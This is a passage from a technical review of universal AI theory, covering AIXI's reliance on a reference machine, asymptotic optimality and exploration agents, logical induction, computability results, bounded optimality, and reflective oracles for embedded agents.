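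For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all policies are equally good. They alter the reference machine so that every program begins with a string of bits, one for each cycle of the agent's life. In a game with two buttons, the machine swaps the buttons in each cycle where the bit is 1. All the strings have equal weight, so a swap is as likely as not, and AIXI has no reason to prefer either button.

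### Could a better reference machine help?

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural. The indifference prior is especially contrived because its machine has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, and the construction stops working if the lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. But excluding such machines because nobody would choose them requires a definition of "unnatural".

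One proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short translation program, and that the standard machine can imitate in the same way. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine does well on the first condition, because it can run the standard machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits. Translation in the other direction has to include a description of the dogmatic policy, but "always press left" is a short description. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone also still has to choose the standard machine. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, which failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

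Leike and Hutter prove that no guarantee of good behaviour for AIXI can hold for every machine. They do not prove that AIXI behaves badly on an ordinary machine, but nobody has found a principled way to identify the machines on which it behaves well. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of machine, though they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

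### Why prediction is different

The choice of machine does much less harm in Solomonoff prediction, the part of AIXI that forecasts a sequence without acting on it. It uses the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. For any deterministic computable sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints it. Changing the machine changes that length, and therefore the bound on errors, by at most a constant.

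Suppose the bound is one error for each bit of program. A sequence with a 1,000-bit program then causes at most 1,000 errors, however long it continues. If a worse machine needs a 100-bit translation program, the bound rises to 1,100. The extra errors are at most 0.01% of a million predictions.

Prediction has this advantage because the next symbol appears whatever the predictor guessed. A predictor that gives a weight of 0.99 to "all the symbols are 0" will drop that hypothesis as soon as it sees a 1. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. (The guarantee for prediction has a limit as well. If the shortest program has more bits than the sequence has symbols so far, the bound allows every prediction to be wrong.)

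AIXI keeps part of Solomonoff's guarantee. Leike and Hutter note that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. In the dogmatic example, AIXI correctly learns that pressing left is worth 0.1 but does not learn the value of pressing right.

Some guarantees about actions also hold for smaller classes of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The process is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other. If the agent also looks further and further ahead over time, the policy with the highest weighted average performance eventually does as well as the best policy, whatever the prior. This holds because the agent can recover from any mistake and always looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

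### Optimality in the long run

Asymptotic optimality asks whether an agent eventually performs as well as possible in every computable environment. It does not use a prior, so nobody can satisfy it by choosing convenient weights. At each cycle t, one compares the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on with the value of the agent's own policy. The difference is the agent's gap:

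$$\text{gap}_t = V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

Here ν is the environment, π is the agent's policy and $h_{<t}$ is the history before cycle t. V* is the highest achievable value. The three versions of asymptotic optimality differ in how the gap has to shrink:

- **Strong:** the gap itself goes to 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak:** the average of the gaps in all the cycles so far goes to 0 with probability 1.
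- **In mean:** the expected gap goes to 0, where the expectation covers all the ways the agent's life could go.

An agent whose gap is 1 in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all other cycles, satisfies only the weak version. By cycle 1,024 it has had 11 bad cycles, an average gap of about 0.01, but the bad cycles never stop. A second agent has a gap of 1 in cycle t with probability 1/t, independently of other cycles, and otherwise 0. Its expected gap is 1/t, which goes to 0, so it is asymptotically optimal in mean. It is not strongly optimal, because with probability 1 it has infinitely many bad cycles.

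Researchers once conjectured that AIXI was strongly asymptotically optimal, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal over all computable environments, and Leike and Hutter credit him with ruling out even the weak version. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* attributes the failure to bad priors, but no prior could make AIXI strongly optimal, because AIXI is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter showing that, for any tolerance below 0.25, every deterministic policy has some computable environment in which its gap from the optimal value doesn't settle within that tolerance.

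An agent like AIXI can also stop exploring under a prior that nobody designed to mislead it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either gives 0 forever or gives 0 up to some unknown cycle and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible starting cycles for the reward of 1, with earlier cycles more likely. Each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

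At the start, the uncertain action already gives a reward with probability 0.25. If it does, trying it has a value of 1. If it doesn't, the agent loses one reward and can return to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying the uncertain action is therefore worth at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the safe action's value of 0.5, so the agent should explore.

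Suppose the agent tries the action again in cycle 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving a reward of 1 in cycle 200, the agent loses half a point in every cycle from then on. Stopping was still the correct decision by the standard of expected reward, which defines AIXI, so that standard conflicts with asymptotic optimality.

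### Agents that keep exploring

Several agents achieve asymptotic optimality by exploring more than AIXI does. One of them uses Thompson sampling. It picks an environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Then it updates its weights and picks again.

Thompson sampling escapes the dogmatic prior. Suppose the true environment, where pressing right gives a reward of 1, has a weight of one in ten thousand. The agent will pick it about once in every ten thousand draws, and will then press right. The reward of 1 rules out the extra environment, where the reward would have been 0. More generally, the weight of the true environment never goes to 0, so the agent keeps sampling it and learns how much reward the best policy gets there.

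*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges in mean to the value of the best policy. It also proves that if the environment always allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of cycles, so the average regret per cycle goes to 0. Regret is the difference between the total reward an agent could have earned from the start and the total it did earn.

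Other agents explore to gain information. Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and the threshold falls over time. Cohen and colleagues explain that a suitable prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so BayesExp explores less often as time passes. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. A related agent, Inq, explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if it discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

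In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing the 2011 theorem. That theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Inq explores at random, so Inq does not contradict it.

Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI, a model-free agent. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, whereas AIXI and the other agents in this section predict what the environment will do and then plan. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but at a fixed rate it takes a random action instead. Kim and Lee prove that its gap eventually stays below any chosen tolerance, provided that its parameters suit that tolerance.

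Kim and Lee's proof requires a "grain of truth", which means that AIQI's list of possible predictors has to include the correct one. This condition is demanding because AIQI's rewards depend on its future behaviour, which in turn depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee can meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device.

### The cost of trying everything

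Asymptotic optimality compares an agent with the best policy from its present position, not from the start of its life. If the agent falls into a trap where every action gives a reward of 0 forever, the best policy from there also gets 0, so the agent counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter therefore doubted that weak asymptotic optimality was a good criterion, and they noted that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows exploring is very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

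The dogmatic example shows the problem if the extra environment is the true one, because pressing right then leads to rewards of 0 forever. AIXI keeps pressing left and earning 0.1. An agent using Thompson sampling eventually samples an environment in which pressing right is optimal, presses right, and earns nothing from then on.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of harm is unavoidable for asymptotically optimal agents. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning near-maximal rewards forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent then causes any given event either to happen or to become inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before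 it could no longer harm itself.

The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a suspicious button five times without benefit and never presses it again. A second environment is identical to the true one until the sixth press, but gives the maximum reward forever after that press. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it also stops after five presses in the second and misses this reward. The second environment is computable, so an agent that stops is not asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press a sixth time and, by the same argument, a seventh time and so on forever.

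If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The probability of survival goes to 0 as the number of presses grows.

A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is available. The theorem does not directly cover AIQI, which only comes within a tolerance of the best value. But AIQI takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, so it also keeps repeating every short sequence of actions, including harmful ones.

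One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he would never know. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, so Cohen and colleagues describe AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable. This tendency may be sensible caution rather than the defect it seemed to be after Orseau's result, although an agent with a dogmatic prior is just as cautious without any good reason.

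The theorem depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment. An agent that could rule out the strange environments in advance would not have to test them. Cohen and colleagues instead replace asymptotic optimality with a weaker goal. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, possibly a human, and asks the mentor to choose an action more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help goes to 0. This guarantee protects the agent only if the mentor avoids disasters.

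### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues use a different pattern of proof for their model of reasoning about mathematics. They state a criterion that any good reasoner should satisfy, prove that a computable reasoner can satisfy it, and then derive other desirable properties from the criterion.

They address a problem with ordinary probability theory, which does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

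In the market that Garrabrant and colleagues define, a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 0.5 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Each day, a separate process publishes more proven theorems. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting only outcomes that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.

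Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share each day risks less than $5 before the proof appears. After 1,000 days, the trader has made $500 and the profit keeps growing, so the reasoner is exploitable.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the reasoner's prices. "Efficiently computable" means the time a trader needs to choose its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit on traders allows a faster reasoner that detects fewer patterns.

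The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues relaxes the requirement in an older argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to lose money. The criterion requires protection only against betting strategies that someone could find efficiently.

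The proof that a reasoner can satisfy the criterion starts with setting prices against a single trader. The trader's orders must change smoothly with the prices, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a standard result in topology, extends this to many statements at once. It guarantees prices at which the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. Its total gain therefore never exceeds $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on.

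The algorithm then combines all the efficiently computable traders into one. It gives each trader a budget, which caps its losses, and scales down the trades of those later in the list. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. But the algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader can never gain more than $1, which means that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market.

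Many properties follow from the criterion by similar reasoning. For example, the price of every statement eventually settles. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, earning more than 20 cents each time at limited risk. The trader would then exploit the market, which the criterion rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given distant digit is a 7.

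Researchers had proposed several of these properties as requirements decades earlier. Haim Gaifman formalised consistency in the limit in 1964, and Leonard Savage discussed probabilities for unknown digits in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues prove formal versions of ten such requirements from their one criterion. These proofs are better evidence than AIXI's top score on the Legg-Hutter measure, because other people had proposed the requirements for their own reasons. The criterion also excludes many reasoners, such as one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever.

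The proof uses an arbitrary ordering of the traders, much as AIXI involves a choice of reference machine. Traders near the front of the list have more influence, but the algorithm satisfies the criterion whatever the order, so all the derived properties hold too. The order does affect how long the algorithm takes to run and how soon its prices become good.

The theorems give no useful limit on either. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time unspecified because it depends on the order of the traders and the order in which the algorithm tries prices. The algorithm clearly needs an enormous amount of computation, because it tests one list of prices after another and, for each list, checks every combination of true and false for the statements being traded. With only 30 statements, there are more than a billion combinations.

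No program can calculate how long to wait for good prices, either. Suppose a program could take any statement and any threshold below $1, such as 99 or 99.9 cents, and name a day after which the statement's price would stay above that threshold if the statement were provable. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so for some threshold it would be too low after the named day. One could then decide whether any statement was provable by searching for a proof and for such a low price at the same time. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for theories able to describe computer programs, so the waiting times are uncomputable.

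The criterion also does not restrict a reasoner's prices over any fixed number of days. A reasoner could set absurd prices for a billion days, follow the algorithm from then on and still satisfy the criterion. No finite record of a reasoner's prices can therefore show whether it satisfies the criterion. Asymptotic optimality likewise does not restrict what an agent does in its first billion cycles.

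## Theorems about computation and approximation

An optimality theorem describes what the ideal agent achieves, but not whether any program can find or approximate its actions. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) set limit-computability as a minimum standard for an ideal agent, meaning that some program's guesses must converge on what the agent would do. They argue that a model that fails this standard is useless as a guide to practical research. They prove that the usual definition of AIXI with an infinite lifetime can fail it, and that a slightly altered version meets it.

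### Levels of incomputability

A function is computable if some program always stops with the right value. When the value is a probability or another real number, the program must take any tolerance, such as 0.001, as input and stop with an answer within it. For a limit-computable function, the program only has to produce guesses that settle on the right value or converge to it. For example, it can guess that another program never halts, and change that guess if the other program does halt.

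A harder question is whether a program that takes a number as its input halts on every input. No program can answer this for every such program, even by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Suppose a program G could. Someone could then write a program P that runs G on P's own code. Given the input n, P ignores G's first n guesses and halts as soon as a later guess is "no". If the guesses settle on "no", P halts on every input, so the right answer is "yes". If they settle on "yes" after, say, 500 guesses, P runs forever on the input 500, so the right answer is "no". G is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

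Logicians arrange such questions in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that reports whether any ordinary program halts. A computer with this oracle could answer every limit-computable question outright. It could also make guesses that settle on the right answer to the harder question, by starting with "yes", asking the oracle about the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and changing to "no" if P runs forever on one of them. The harder question therefore belongs one level above the limit-computable ones. A stronger oracle, for questions about computers that have halting oracles, leads to the next level up.

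### Why no program computes AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whatever the reference machine. If a program could compute AIXI, another program could run it to implement an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight, say 1/1,000.

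AIXI earns nothing in this environment. It learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, so the value it expects from that policy falls towards 0 and eventually drops below 1/1,000. But the environment has also predicted every reward correctly, so the environment still has at least its original weight, and any other action is worth at least 1/1,000. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, so it would now take a different action from the one it does take, which is a contradiction.

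An agent with a fixed lifetime of, say, 100 cycles can meet only finitely many histories, so some program contains a finite table listing AIXI's action for each one, although nobody can tell which table is right. Leike and Hutter therefore ask for one program that takes the lifetime as an input and works for every lifetime, and no such program exists.

### Is AIXI limit-computable?

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI's actions are limit-computable. In 2015, he and Leike wrote that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they used a different definition of AIXI. The two definitions differ in the agent's lifetime, in how ties between actions are treated, and in how rewards are counted when an environment stops.

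Ties cause trouble for any lifetime. Suppose the estimated scores of the actions left and right both converge on 0.5, with left slightly ahead after one hour, right after two, left after three and so on. A program that always outputs the action with the higher estimate will switch forever. Either action would be fine, but the program can't detect the tie, because a small difference might still appear later.

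The difficulty disappears if the agent accepts a small loss. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program can keep naming the same action until the other is ahead by more than 0.01. Because the estimates converge, it switches only a finite number of times. Leike and Hutter get the same effect by rounding the scores to a grid. They call a policy ε-optimal if its value is always within ε of the best possible.

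Another problem arises only when the lifetime is infinite. Some environments on AIXI's list may stop producing output, which Leike and Hutter informally describe as the environment ending. The original definition of value for an infinite lifetime, which they call iterative, counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose an agent knows that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01, followed by rewards of 0 forever. Under the iterative definition, the first action is worth 0, so the agent chooses the second.

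That is a strange choice for an agent that is supposed to maximise reward, and it also makes the agent harder to compute. Checking that a future goes on forever resembles checking that a program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter replace the iterative definition with a recursive one, which counts each reward as it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. The agent in the example then takes the reward of 1. Their results for AIXI are as follows:

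| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Not computable; at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Infinite lifetime, iterative value | Not limit-computable on some reference machines; at most two levels above | Not limit-computable on some reference machines if ε is small; at most one level above |
| Infinite lifetime, recursive value | Not computable; at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |

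Hutter's 2012 statement refers to the one-line formula, which assumes a finite lifetime. A program can approximate the formula's sum over programs from below by running more of them for longer, so each action's score is limit-computable. If one action scores strictly higher than the rest, the program's guesses at the best action eventually settle on it, but if actions tie for the highest score, the guesses may never settle. For a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that finding exactly optimal actions is at most one level above limit-computable, but they don't prove that it is harder than limit-computable. Hutter's statement therefore holds for the scores, and for actions within a small tolerance of optimal. The 2015 announcement applies to AIXI with an infinite lifetime and iterative value, on particular reference machines.

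The tolerance matters little, because ε can shrink towards 0 over the agent's life at any computable rate. Agents that explore more than AIXI can also be limit-computable. Leike describes one, based on BayesExp, that is weakly asymptotically optimal. Limit-computability is still a low standard for a model meant to guide builders, as a comparison with stronger kinds of approximation shows.

### Four meanings of "approximation"

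The claim that a program approximates an ideal agent can mean any of four things. The weakest is that a theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate, as with the limit-computable version of AIXI. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision" in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

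Suppose a computer is adding up the weights of all the programs that print a certain history. After a day, it has found such programs with a total weight of 0.30, and others with a total weight of 0.25 are still running and might yet print the history. The true sum is between 0.30 and 0.55. More time can only raise the lower bound, but the upper bound may never fall to the true sum, because some of the remaining programs run forever without printing anything more. Leike and Hutter call a procedure like this an anytime algorithm, because a user can stop it at any moment and take its current answer.

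Convergence with a rate is a stronger claim, because it limits the error for a given amount of work. Leike and Hutter prove something of this kind for an agent that already knows its environment, if that environment is computable and never ends. The agent can ignore the distant future. For example, if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, rewards after the next 51 cycles carry less than 0.5% of the total weight. Planning 51 cycles ahead therefore leaves half of a 1% error tolerance for rounding. However, with two actions and two possible results per cycle, there are about 5 × 10³⁰ possible futures of that length, so checking them all is infeasible even though the amount of work is known.

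If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff prediction makes at most E plus some multiple of the square root of E. When E is 10,000, the number of extra errors is at most that multiple of 100. This bound shows how quickly the ideal predictor learns from data, but it doesn't make the predictions any easier to compute.

A program may instead be optimal among all programs within a resource bound. Hutter designed AIXI*tl* to do at least as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per action. In each cycle, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate. Candidates with inflated estimates would always be chosen, so AIXI*tl* first searches for proofs that a candidate never overestimates its expected reward under the universal prior, and admits only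 the candidates for which it finds such a proof.

Suppose one candidate recommends left with an estimate of 0.3, another recommends right with 0.6, and a third recommends left with 0.9. If AIXI*tl* has found proofs for the first two but not the third, it presses right.

AIXI*tl* takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ in every cycle, since it may have to run each candidate for t steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, a computer that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. Hutter describes AIXI*tl* as provably optimal but computationally intractable.

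The guarantee is also narrower than "optimal" suggests. The theorem excludes even an excellent program if the search finds no proof that its estimates are sound. The estimates depend on the universal prior, so a dogmatic prior misleads AIXI*tl* just as it misleads AIXI. AIXI*tl* also takes vastly more than t steps, so the theorem compares it with programs that have far less computing time.

The last claim is that a program only resembles AIXI, following its general plan with some parts replaced. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, uses a data-compression method in place of the sum over all programs. Theorems about the replacement parts may be correct, but they don't establish that the whole program is close to AIXI. Experiments can show how well such a program performs, but they can't generally measure how far its choices are from AIXI's, because nobody can compute AIXI's choices.

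### The best program for a given machine

AIXI and AIXI*tl* both begin with an ideal that ignores the cost of computing. Russell and Subramanian begin with the machine. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a boundedly optimal program is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in P_M} V(p, M, E)$$

where $P_M$ is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected performance of M when it runs p in E. Time spent on a decision counts in V because the environment keeps changing while the machine computes. Suppose one program finds an action worth 1.0 after ten seconds, another finds an action worth 0.9 after one second, and each second of delay costs 0.05. The slow program scores 0.5 and the fast one 0.85. AIXI's definition cannot express this difference, since its agent always answers in time.

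Russell and Subramanian make three claims: that bounded optimality is desirable, that people can construct provably bounded-optimal programs, and that AI can usefully be described as the study of bounded optimality. They consider the first uncontroversial and spend most of the paper on the second. They admit that the third "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

The main advantage is that a real machine can always run the ideal program, as with the eight-megabyte chess computer. But proving that the program exists does not help anyone find it, and nobody can find AIXI's table for a lifetime of 100 cycles either. The designer also has to specify the environments and their probabilities, which are seldom known for a household robot or a chatbot. The ideal program also depends on the machine, so a program that is perfectly timed for one processor may be the wrong choice for the next.

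Russell and Subramanian respond partly by restricting the problem to a class of agent designs for which they can find the best configuration efficiently. They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when the problems are hard enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine.

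Some programs must be told in advance how much time they may use. If more time never makes such a program's answer worse, a machine four times as fast can make up for not knowing the deadline. The program is run with allowances of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and the latest finished answer is kept. If the deadline comes after 14 seconds, the runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds have finished and the 8-second run is one second short. A designer who knew the deadline would have used all 14 seconds for a single run. On a machine four times as fast, the run with a 16-second allowance also finishes before the deadline, so its answer is at least as good as that of the 14-second run. The factor of four is enough for any deadline that leaves time for at least the shortest run.

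The size of the constant matters, however. For a fixed l of 100, the factor $2^l$ in AIXI*tl*'s running time is also a constant, so a theorem that holds up to an unspecified constant may describe a practical program or one that takes longer than the age of the universe to act. Bounded optimality is therefore a more useful problem than AIXI's for anyone who has to build an agent, but so far researchers have solved it exactly only in simple settings.

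### AIXI is missing from its own list

A frictionless pulley is a useful idealisation because real pulleys behave more like it as their friction falls. AIXI's separation from its world is harder to defend this way, because giving the agent more computing power does not help it represent a world that contains agents like itself.

AIXI's list of possible environments generally leaves out worlds that contain a second AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this is because AIXI has a higher level of incomputability than the environments on its list. Lengthening the list does not solve the problem by itself, since the best agent for the longer list usually falls outside that list too.

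Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI's separation from its world to that of a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating him.

Game theorists had already encountered the problem of priors that leave out the actual opponents. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever and use Bayes' rule to learn how their opponents play. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the opponents' actual strategies, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who expect their opponents to use strategies from it.

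*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player always earns more by defecting, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the opponent to defect in round 50 does best by defecting in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best reply may not be in the class. Before 2016, researchers had solved the grain of truth problem only for toy classes like the one without tit-for-tat.

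### Reflective oracles

Two players who try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. A reflective oracle avoids this regress by answering questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. It also has some freedom when T might fail to halt.

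Allowing the oracle to answer randomly prevents a paradox. Suppose a machine T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, T always outputs 0, so the answer is wrong. If the oracle always answers no, T always outputs 1, so the answer is again wrong. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case where random answers are allowed.

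Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. Their procedure builds tables of answers to the first k questions, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. With k = 10, there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables. The procedure checks a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, then tries to extend it to one more question. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each table has finitely many extensions, so every answer eventually converges.

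They then replace AIXI's list with all the environments that a program with access to the oracle can generate, including every computable environment. Such a program can also compute an optimal policy for a prior over the new list, so the list can include worlds in which other agents follow such policies. In this sense, a reflective version of AIXI can represent other agents as powerful as itself.

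This alone does not guarantee good behaviour in an unknown game. Leike and colleagues give the example of matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, the first wins if the two sides match, and the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But dogmatic priors can make both players expect a reward of 0 forever if they change strategy, so neither does, even though each prior gives the true environment positive probability.

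Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. In any computable game, even if the agents start without knowing its rules, the probability that each agent is within ε of a best response converges to 1 for every ε > 0. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and exploring everything is still dangerous.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, strengthened these results in 2025. They say that the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players in a known game, entirely correctly, and they supply a proof. In a known repeated game, the proof requires only that players assign positive probability to anything that could actually happen. For unknown games, it requires the stronger condition that players give positive weight to the true combination of game and opponents. They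 also extend the construction beyond two actions.

All the players in these theorems use the same oracle, which keeps their predictions about one another consistent even if they don't know each other's strategies. Separately built machines have nothing comparable in practice. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of reflective AIXI, partly because its limit-computable oracle gives it an anytime algorithm. But they consider its use of unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

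### Predicting actions as well as percepts

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to use a prior that predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts (observations paired with rewards). AIXI's own prior treats actions as outside inputs. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent "joint AIXI" when its prior is a universal distribution over both actions and percepts. According to them, researchers usually assumed that such a distribution would fail, but nobody had proved it.

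The test environment is almost trivial. It has two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. The joint distribution can fail to learn this rule. For some sequences of actions, the total probability it gives to the correct rewards falls to 0. This happens, for example, if it repeatedly gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.9, since 0.9 to the power of 100 is about 0.00003. With AIXI's prior, this cannot continue indefinitely. If the rule has a weight of 1/1,000 in that prior, the total probability never falls below 1/1,000, so AIXI can give the correct reward a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times.

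Wyeth and Hutter also prove a positive result. The joint distribution's probabilities may add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the distribution eventually predicts every deterministic computable environment correctly, whatever the agent does. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments with randomness.

The failure is less damaging than it looks, because it requires an incomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause trouble, and joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, may never produce one. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether the agent behaves well in reasonable environments. They have shown that the simplest repair lacks one of AIXI's guarantees, but not that it fails in use.

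*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops joint prediction into a theory of several agents. Each agent holds beliefs about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment together, so its own choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Self-AIXI, an earlier variant from 2023, also predicts its own actions, but it treats its policy and the environment as independent, so its choices can't provide this evidence.

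Suppose two copies of an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent defects if it regards the other's choice as independent of its own, because defecting gives a higher reward in either case. Now suppose the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability q, whatever that choice is. Cooperating has an expected reward of 3q, and defecting has q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

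The paper derives the link between similar agents from the universal prior. A program can describe an agent once and run it twice. If the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and the rest of the world takes 500, a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,500 bits, while one with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,500. Any particular unrelated opponent therefore gets far less weight than a copy, although there are many possible unrelated opponents. The paper proves that under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about the environment. It does not prove that the agent will consider another player similar enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

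The main theorem about behaviour shows that if each agent's list of universes contains a grain of truth, the agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is close to the best reply according to its own beliefs. The paper then uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition while considering every computable universe. Because the equilibrium depends on the agents' own beliefs, an agent that is wrong about the results of actions it never takes may remain in equilibrium indefinitely, much as AIXI with a dogmatic prior keeps pressing left.

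## Judgements about example decisions

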